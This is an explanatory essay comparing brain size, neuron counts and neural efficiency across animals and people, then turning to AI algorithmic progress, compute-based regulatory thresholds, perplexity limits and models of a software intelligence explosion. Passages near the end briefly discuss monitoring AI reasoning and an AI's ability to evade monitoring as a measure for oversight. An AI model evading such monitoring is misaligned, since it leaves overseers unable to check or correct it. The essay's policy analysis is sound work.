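*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers each part of Cannell's argument. Representing a bit reliably may take more energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so the minimum loss stays the same. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space moves its bits without using any energy. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has at most 16 bits to erase, which takes under 0.32 electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy), compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell allows for a synapse.

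Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which turn the energy in their bits into heat, as brains do. Recovering that energy would take a reversible computer, which he says almost nobody is trying to build. He also thinks the figure of 0.32 electronvolts leaves out the wires and switches that a real multiplier needs. But he accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

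That concession settles the physics part of the dispute. The brain is far from Landauer's limit, and other evidence supports this. A 1998 study that Carlsmith cites found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the limit. Ma and Guo put the brain's efficiency as high as 79% of the limit, but their theory implies that the brain has over 10,000 times as much memory as the highest estimate from synapses.

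Cannell's narrower claim, that engineers using familiar methods can't do much better than a brain, is harder to judge because it depends on what engineers will find practical. Even if the claim is right, it concerns only the energy each operation takes. His article deliberately leaves out how well the brain's learned methods suit its tasks, which is much of what intelligence means when it is defined as efficiency. As in Perrier's bound, a better method can save energy even on hardware that can't be improved.

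## Brain size, neuron number and neural efficiency in animals and people

One brain may be more capable than another because it has more computing resources or because it uses them better. We can't tell these explanations apart using Cannell's table of training compute, because its six whole brains rank in the same order by size and by learning time. Biologists have compared many more species, and psychologists have compared people with each other.

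### Absolute and relative brain size

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. Many researchers therefore correct brain size for body size, reasoning that a large body needs a large brain to run it. The best-known correction is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports an EQ of 7 or 8 for people, the highest of any species, and 1.3 for African elephants. But EQ also puts elephants level with camels and walruses, and capuchin monkeys above the great apes, neither of which fits how these animals behave.

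The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an attempt to estimate how much brain an animal has left for thinking after running its body. Although EQ is a ratio, it measures an amount of machinery rather than efficiency, because it doesn't divide achievement by anything.

That estimate depends heavily on how much brain mass is expected to increase with body mass. Researchers usually assume that expected brain mass is proportional to body mass raised to some power k. Suppose one monkey has 16 times the body mass of another and 3 times the brain mass. If k is two-thirds, a common choice for mammals, the larger monkey should have 6.3 times the brain mass, so its relative brain size is less than half the smaller one's. *A farewell to EQ* instead estimates k at about 0.27 by comparing males and females of the same primate species, since the sexes differ in body size but presumably not much in ability.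 The larger monkey should then have only 2.1 times the brain mass, so its relative brain size is 1.4 times the smaller one's. Relative brain size calculated with this lower k also fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

In 2007, the psychologist Robert Deaner and his colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted general ability in primates. They took their ability score from *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (2006), which combined published results from nine kinds of experiment and ranked great apes highest. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, were both good predictors, but the measures that corrected for body size weren't. Deaner still thought some correction was probably necessary. Without one, it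 would be puzzling that men have larger brains than women but no consistent advantage in IQ, and that elephants and whales don't seem to be more intelligent than people.

Deaner's team had to combine experiments that different researchers had run in different ways. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues instead gave the same two tests to 567 mammals and birds from 36 species. In the first test, an animal finds food in container A three times, then watches someone move the food to container B. It passes if it searches in B. In the second, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent one, and the animal has to go round to the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food.

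The table shows the percentage of the differences in species' scores that each measure explained. A measure that predicted every species' score perfectly would explain 100%.

| Measure of brain size | All species | Primates only |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute volume | 43–60% | 55–68% |
| Volume above or below that expected for the body | 3% | 18–30% |
| EQ | 33% | 17% |

The ranges cover different tests, and the single figures are for a combined score. Absolute volume explained the most in both groups. The other two measures correct for body size, but across all species one explained eleven times as much as the other, so the result depends heavily on which correction is used.

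Among primates, diet mattered as well as brain size, and species that eat more kinds of food did better. Brain volume and diet together explained 80% of the differences in performance between species, and diet had the larger independent effect. A varied diet may favor flexible thinking, or it may simply supply the energy that a large brain needs.

The results for absolute volume are also less certain outside the primates. The Asian elephant had the largest brain of any species tested and the lowest score on the container test. Among the 13 non-primate species, larger brains went with better scores on the cylinder test but not on the container test. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the data and concludes that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the container test. But that comparison included only three bird species and one rodent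 species, too few to show that birds and rodents lack self-control.

### Crows and elephants

As Lefebvre (2012) explains in *Primate encephalization*, a primate brain that is twice as heavy as another has about twice as many neurons, which isn't true of rodents. Absolute brain size may therefore predict ability in primates because it reflects the number of neurons.

Crows allow a test of this idea, because their brains are far smaller than those of apes. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) found in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* that these three kinds of bird did as well as great apes on tests like the transparent cylinder. Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains* that brain size did predict scores among the birds, and failed to do so only when birds and primates were compared on the same scale.

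Neuron counts explain much of this. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that the brains of parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Tanya Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, reports that the team examined 28 species and counted up to 2.17 billion neurons in songbirds and 3.14 billion in parrots. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the forebrain, which does much of the learning and planning. The largest-brained crows and parrots have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains.

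Whether a crow is more efficient than a monkey therefore depends on whether we measure efficiency per gram of brain or per neuron. If a crow matches a monkey on a test with a much lighter brain, it achieves more per gram, which can be read as evidence that its brain is better designed. But if the two also have the same number of forebrain neurons, the crow achieves about the same per neuron, and the result can be read as evidence that ability depends on the number of neurons.

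The cylinder is also an easy test, since the animal only has to hold back one movement. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird did well on it. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* questions whether the cylinder measures their self-control properly. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* provides better evidence for crows by comparing ravens and great apes on a wider range of problems.

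The elephant is harder to explain by counting neurons. To count them, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues turned the brain of one adult male into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained those that came from neurons, and counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. The table shows their results alongside figures for people and two much smaller animals.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or forebrain |
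|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Guppy | 4.8 mg | 4.3 million | 0.6 million |
| Honey bee | about 1 mg | 0.8–1 million | – |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex weighs twice as much as a person's but has a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than the whole brain, accounts for people's greater abilities.

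This is plausible, since the extra neurons in the cerebellum may help to control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. But the researchers had earlier proposed that ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which would put the elephant far ahead of people. They settled on the cortex alone after seeing the elephant's neuron counts, so the elephant isn't an independent test of the narrower claim, though other large-brained species could be.

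The human figures are uncertain too. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the human brain could have anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the lowest is nearly twice the elephant's count, so humans do seem to have more cortical neurons than elephants.

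Neurons also vary in how much computation they do. Neurons in the elephant's cortex are on average 10 to 40 times as large as those of other mammals, and a larger neuron may have more synapses. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's operations per second starts from synapses, so by his method the elephant might be closer to a person in computation than it is in neuron count.

### What a bee can do with a million neurons

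A honey bee has an estimated 810,000 neurons according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, or 960,000 according to BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain*. Either number is about a hundred-thousandth of the human one, and by the first estimate, roughly half of the bee's neurons process what it sees. Yet bees can learn abstract relations such as "same" and "different". *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes experiments in which a bee gets sugar water for choosing the right visual target, then must apply the relation to new targets to show that it has learned it. Bees can also look for food after passing a certain number of landmarks.

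These abilities may require very few neurons, even though they sound advanced because people associate them with language and mathematics. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* shows that four artificial neurons can estimate how many items are in a scene if they inspect the items one after another. According to *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, a later model needed only one neuron and did about as well as real bees. Bees seem to use the same method, checking items in turn even when there are only a few. This takes longer than taking in a small number at a glance, as mammals can.

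That makes the bee efficient in neurons but not in time. It also makes ranking minds by a few impressive tasks look unreliable. If one neuron is enough for counting, success at counting is weak evidence of how much a mind can do in general, as Deep Blue's success at chess was.

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, ask what large brains are for if small ones can do so much. They answer partly that large animals need larger neurons for physical reasons. Large brains also repeat the same circuits many times, which sharpens the senses, adds storage and lets the brain process more things at once. Chittka and Niven doubt that such additions produce new kinds of behaviour, and suspect that how circuits connect matters more.

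Their argument is strong against the idea that every gram of brain adds the same amount of intelligence, but weaker against the idea that the amount of machinery matters. More storage and parallel processing are extra resources, and a mind with enough of them might manage tasks that a smaller one can't begin. Bees can learn "same" and "different", but no bee has learned a language, and the four-neuron network doesn't help explain why.

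### Breeding for larger brains

Nearly all the evidence from comparing species is correlational, as *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* stresses. Species with large brains also tend to live longer, grow up more slowly and eat better food, and any of these might affect how they do on a test. The choice of species, data and measure can also decide the result. *Whatever you want* says that inconsistent results are the rule in research on primate brains, and that body size alone accounts for over 90% of the differences in brain size between primates.

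An experiment on guppies comes closer to showing cause. Researchers bred these small fish for large or small brains relative to their bodies, with three separate lines in each direction. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) examined 53 females from the fifth generation. The large-brained fish had brains about 15.4% heavier than those of the small-brained fish, with 11.9% more neurons. Earlier tests had shown that the large-brained fish were better at learning mazes, learning about numbers and changing their choice when the rewarded option changed. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision doesn't explain the results.

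Here the researchers chose which fish bred, so differences in diet or habitat can't explain the link. But a gene that enlarges the brain might also improve learning in some other way, and breeding for brain size would spread both effects. The experiment also can't separate the effect of neuron number from that of brain size, because the two increased together.

*When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports that, among 19 male mice, those with larger brains didn't have more neurons. The rule that larger brains have more neurons may thus fail for ordinary individuals within a species, even where it holds between species or between selectively bred lines.

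### Brain volume and test scores in people

Many studies have compared people's brain volume, measured with a scanner, with their scores on intelligence tests. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 of them, covering more than 8,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.24. Brain volume therefore accounted for about 6% of the variance in scores (the square of the correlation). An earlier analysis by Michael McDaniel had found a correlation of 0.33, but Pietschnig's team found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished.

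A correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ is real but small. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, a person whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

The other 94% of the variance includes any differences in how efficiently people use their brains, but also schooling, health, motivation, luck on the day and errors in both measurements. Given the results from mice, the 6% doesn't necessarily reflect extra neurons. Cortical neuron counts vary between people by a factor of two or more, though part of that may be counting error.

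The cause of the link is uncertain too. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, might improve both brain growth and test scores. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues compared siblings and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. Differences between families, such as income, therefore can't explain the whole correlation.

### Less activity on easy problems, more on hard ones

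If size explains so little, more able people may use their brains more efficiently. In 1988, Richard Haier and colleagues injected eight men with slightly radioactive sugar and gave them Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which each problem is a pattern with a missing piece. A PET scan then showed how much sugar each part of the brain had taken up. Men with higher scores tended to have used less, and the correlation between score and sugar use was as strong as about −0.8 in some areas.

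This was the start of the neural efficiency hypothesis, which holds that brighter people's brains are less active during mental work. But with only eight people, a correlation of −0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to −0.96, and the strongest correlation among many brain areas is likely to be an overestimate.

Neubauer and Fink reviewed the later research in *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009). Most early studies supported the hypothesis, but later results were mixed and varied with sex, task type, task difficulty and brain area. Neubauer and Fink concluded that abler people show less brain activity mainly in the frontal areas and on tasks that are easy or moderately difficult for them, including tasks they have practised enough to find a good strategy. On very complex tasks, abler people seem to use more of their brains than others.

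Despite this reversal, abler people may remain more efficient on hard problems. Suppose Ann needs half as many mental steps as Ben for any problem, but Ben gives up after 50. If Ann keeps going, she will take more steps than Ben on any problem that takes her more than 50.

| Problem | Steps Ann takes | Steps Ben takes | Who solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 20 | both |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | Ann |

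Ann is twice as efficient as Ben on both problems, but her brain does less work than his on the first and more on the second. People who can stop when they like can choose how much effort to put in, so a brain scan of that effort can't by itself show who is more efficient.

The link between intelligence and brain activity also differs between brain areas. In 2013, Ulrike Basten and colleagues scanned the brains of 52 adults during a memory task. People with higher intelligence scores showed a larger increase in activity in the areas that become more active as such tasks get harder, and a smaller decrease in the areas that become less active. If both kinds of change count as effort, people with higher scores were less efficient in the first set of areas and more efficient in the second.

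### Why lower activity need not mean less computation

A PET scan with radioactive sugar measures energy use, and the more common fMRI scan measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. Neither counts operations. In simple terms,

energy used = number of operations × energy per operation.

A brain that uses 10% less energy on a task may perform 10% fewer operations, or the same number with 10% less energy each. The first saving corresponds to the algorithm in Perrier's bound and the second to the hardware. Only the first would mean that the more able person thinks in a better way.

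Lower activity in a scan may also have other explanations. The work may have moved to a brain area the researcher isn't examining, or a person who answers quickly may spend more of the scan waiting for the next problem, which lowers their average activity. The psychologist Russell Poldrack argued in 2015 that calling a less active brain "efficient" often just restates the scan result. He thought the term should apply only when two brains perform the same computation for the same length of time and one uses less energy.

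The possible energy savings are also small compared with the brain's total energy use. A demanding task usually raises that use by less than 5% above the resting level, so the brains of more and less able people both use about 20 watts. If energy is a rough guide to computation, their brains do nearly equal amounts of it, although their test scores may differ widely. Differences in intelligence between healthy people therefore fit the resource-based meaning poorly. They fit the efficiency-based meaning better, mainly because people get different results from similar amounts of energy rather than because abler brains show less activity in scans.

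### What a brain gives up for efficiency

A brain that saves energy may lose something else. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, describe four properties that matter in any mind, natural or artificial:

- Performance is how well it produces the intended result.
- Efficiency is how little time, energy and machinery it uses to do so.
- Robustness is how well it keeps working when something damages or disturbs it.
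- Flexibility is how well it copes with a wide range of inputs.

Improving one of these usually makes another worse. The most familiar case is the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which biologists have found in many species. Someone judging a blurry picture does better after a longer look, because each moment adds a little information. If a single look is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of nine independent looks is right 73% of the time.

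Nine copies of the same circuit could reach 73% accuracy in a single look if their errors were independent. Chittka and Niven describe this kind of repetition in large brains. It uses more neurons to save time, whereas the bee that counts items one by one uses fewer neurons and takes longer. The copies also make a brain more robust, because if three of the nine stopped working, the other six would still do better than one. A healthy animal tested in a quiet room would show no benefit from that reserve, so it would seem to have more neurons than it needs.

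Saving resources doesn't always involve a trade-off. Del Giudice and Crespi cite simulated evolution in which networks that had to limit the resources used by their connections split into specialised modules, which can also improve performance. Chittka and Niven suggest that modules like these may matter more than brain size.

Flexibility often takes the most computation of the four. A person can plan a route by picturing the streets and comparing ways through them, or follow a habit learned on earlier trips. The habit takes less computation but fails when a road closes. Practice may therefore reduce brain activity partly by replacing planning with habit. A driver who thinks least on the usual road may be no better than anyone else at finding a detour.

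## Whether more computation can replace better thinking

How quickly a driver finds a detour depends on the driver's search method as well as on how fast the driver thinks. Trying every combination of 40 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to turn at each of 40 junctions, takes 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. A method that needs n³ steps for n choices takes 64,000. A computer that performs a million steps per second would need almost 13 days for the first method and less than a tenth of a second for the second.

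With a thousand times as much hardware, the computer could try every combination of about 50 choices in the same 13 days, only ten more than before. The same upgrade would let the n³ method handle 400 choices instead of 40. The n³ method's advantage depends on the size of the problem. With nine choices, it is slower, taking 729 steps while trying every combination takes 512. The two are about equal at ten choices, and at 40 the n³ method is 17 million times as fast.

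Many computer scientists believed that, for some problems, the number of steps had to grow exponentially in the worst case. One is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for 3-SAT, found by AI, that avoids exponential growth. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the exponent grows more slowly than the number of choices. As a simplified example, not the actual result, if the exponent were the square root of the number of choices, 1.1 trillion steps would be enough for 1,600 choices, and a thousand times as much hardware could handle 2,500 in the same time.

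An apparent limit on how much computation better thinking can save may thus reflect only the methods people have found so far. The 3-SAT methods also came from models that took a lot of compute to train. More computation can lead to better thinking when a mind uses it to look for better methods.

### How researchers divide AI progress

AI developers have used more compute and better methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual approach, which starts with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method, such as improved filtering of the training data, shifts the curve to the left because a developer needs less compute for the same capability. The size of the shift measures algorithmic progress. If a developer needs a sixth of the compute it needed before, its effective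 compute is six times its physical compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this shift from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 tests. Many tests become too easy for leading models within a year or two, so they first placed all the models and tests on one scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50% on it. They then assumed that

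C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods.

They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Leading models gained 0.55 points of capability a year, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement and extra compute for the rest.

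The sixfold figure is very uncertain because the three families of Meta models give different values of k. A low k means compute contributes little, so the estimated contribution of methods is larger.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

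Like Cannell's formula, this one includes only training compute, so it treats the whole benefit of reasoning models' extra inference compute as an improvement in method. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from using more computation at inference.

### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, but they had too little data to test this. Davidson imagines a new design that would violate this assumption by making training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

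Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such effects in real models. Ho and others had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and most innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together, they made a small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the effects partly overlap. Even with published estimates for innovations that the team didn't test, the total gain was about 76-fold.

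The team then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the gap widened as they grew. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a 29th to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A later change in how developers balance a model's size against its data contributes a factor of 3.7, and the innovations that help equally at every scale contribute only 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically, depends on scale.

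These results rely on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the final figures considerably. The study also leaves out training after pretraining. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that one efficiency factor applies to training runs of every size, just as no single factor describes the n³ method's advantage.

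If the gains do depend on scale, nobody can cleanly divide progress between compute and algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas. Researchers usually assume that

C = A × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. But if better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them, an extreme version would be

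C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Consider a developer that starts with A and T both at 10, so that C is 100, and raises both to 100.

| What improves first | C at the start | C after the first improvement | C after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The developer ends up with the same capability whether compute or algorithms improve first. If compute improves first, each seems to contribute a factor of ten. If algorithms improve first, they seem to contribute nothing, and compute seems to contribute a factor of 100.

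The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs of the same compute grows by about 63% each year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

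Algorithmic progress could continue even if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed amount, they might look for different improvements. Davidson also thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so growth in scale would explain only a small part of the progress they measure.

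### Training compute as a legal threshold

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His company, Anthropic, has records of its own training runs that outside researchers lack. But if the benefits of algorithms depend on scale, "dominated" can't mean that algorithms would have produced most of the growth without more compute. A safer conclusion is that capability has grown much faster than compute alone would explain.

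Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations to train, which backslashN notes includes the stages after pretraining. That is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

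Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, developers can match a model that took 10^26 operations with 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Lowering the threshold tenfold would then make up for about 15 months of progress. If the compute needed falls 50-fold a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the same cut would make up for only seven months.

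BackslashN sees a similar problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of computers. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish new algorithms, because anyone with enough computers to use them would be monitored. That reasoning fails if unmonitored developers can get dangerous results from fewer computers. The problem would be less severe if gains from new algorithms depend on scale, since small developers would benefit less from a published algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains were less than a hundredfold at small scales but in the thousands at large ones. However, their study ends in 2023, and later methods may be more useful to small developers.

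McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as the size of a single training run. A compute threshold is still useful as an easy first check, because developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it but can't test its abilities until later.

### Perplexity as an alternative

Pachocki proposes using perplexity as a shared measure of progress. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this case is 0.69.

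Unlike compute, which measures only what goes into training, perplexity measures how well the resulting model predicts text. A more efficient training method therefore lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same. Perplexity covers only this one task, but Pachocki defends the choice of task by arguing that AI developers' other methods mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

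Pachocki expects models to gain important new abilities when their log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone towards that would be a replacement for current monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

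Such limits may be needed soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's results from testing its models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would take nine years at the earlier rate but only about 15 months at the later one.

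Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures he gives for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
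| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. A limit of 0.88 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but their index scores rise from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's other two objections are that developers could respond to a limit by altering the training or the test's format to change their figures, and that they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover and which could be more dangerous.

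Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each need 20 bits to encode a sentence, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 16. The first uses 2 bits per token and the second 1.25, though they predict the sentence equally well. Measuring bits per character on the same text would correct for this, but it wouldn't answer Kaplan's objections.

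Kaplan says researchers can use perplexity to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on capability. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems better than a limit on perplexity alone, since a developer could stay within such a limit and still build a far more capable model.

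### Many weak minds against one strong mind

A developer can also use more computation to run more copies of a model, and enough copies might substitute for a better model. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks separately what a mind gains from a larger brain, from faster thought and from a larger population of thinkers.

He argues that human ancestors' brains kept growing even though brains use a lot of energy, so extra size must have continued to bring benefits. This is reasonable evidence that the benefits didn't quickly run out. But we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from size alone, because the brain's organisation was evolving too.

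One fast mind can replace many slower ones more easily than the reverse. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast can do the work of a thousand slower copies by taking their jobs one after another. But if a proof has a thousand steps and each depends on the one before, a thousand slower copies can't finish it any sooner than one of them could.

Yudkowsky's example for population is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played more than 50,000 people over the internet. They voted on each move, and four young players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The crowd played much better than a typical member would have alone, though the advisers may deserve most of the credit. Voters can choose only among moves that somebody has thought of, and the ten-thousandth average player is unlikely to suggest a brilliant move that the others missed.

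Economists' standard model of research ignores this problem because it adds everyone's effort into one sum. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the model implies an absurd result. Some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks:

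1. People can do every research task, while AI can do only a share α of them. Tadepalli calls this share capability.
2. On the tasks AI can do, one unit of compute produces an amount of work ν, which he calls efficiency. With Z units of compute, AI supplies as much labour as X = νZ human researchers.
3. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one task can only partly make up for too little work on another.
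4. Research produces better AI, which raises both capability and efficiency. Each further improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

Capability here means the breadth of what AI can do. Efficiency includes doing a task better as well as doing it more cheaply.

How much research gets done depends on how easily work on one task can replace work on another. For one plausible value of that substitutability (σ = 0.5), L human researchers and X units of AI labour together produce

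R = 1 ÷ [α²/X + (1 − α)²/L].

This applies when people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do so many tasks that there is too little AI labour for each one, people also work on those tasks, and R is L + X. The table shows the results for 100 human researchers.

| AI labour, in researchers | All effort in one sum | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
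| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 400 | 9,920 | about 505,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, increasing its labour from 1,000 to a million researchers raises output only from 364 to 400, because the 100 people still have to do the other half, which limits output. Capability can't replace efficiency either. With AI labour of 1,000, raising capability from 90% to 99% of tasks adds almost nothing, because the same labour has to cover more tasks. The model that uses one sum includes neither effect, since its result doesn't depend on the share of tasks AI can do.

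### Whether AI research could keep speeding up by itself

Tadepalli uses his model to study a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more computers or human researchers. He calculates two returns on cumulative research effort. The efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles when that effort doubles. The capability return is how many times the ceiling on research doubles when that effort doubles. The ceiling is how much people could achieve with unlimited AI labour on the tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the lower one determines how fast progress eventually accelerates.

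Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in AI efficiency by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff at AI companies. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. He counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, the share that earlier researchers attributed to better software, because an explosion of this kind would have to happen without more compute. With σ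 at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six uncertain inputs.

| Return | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

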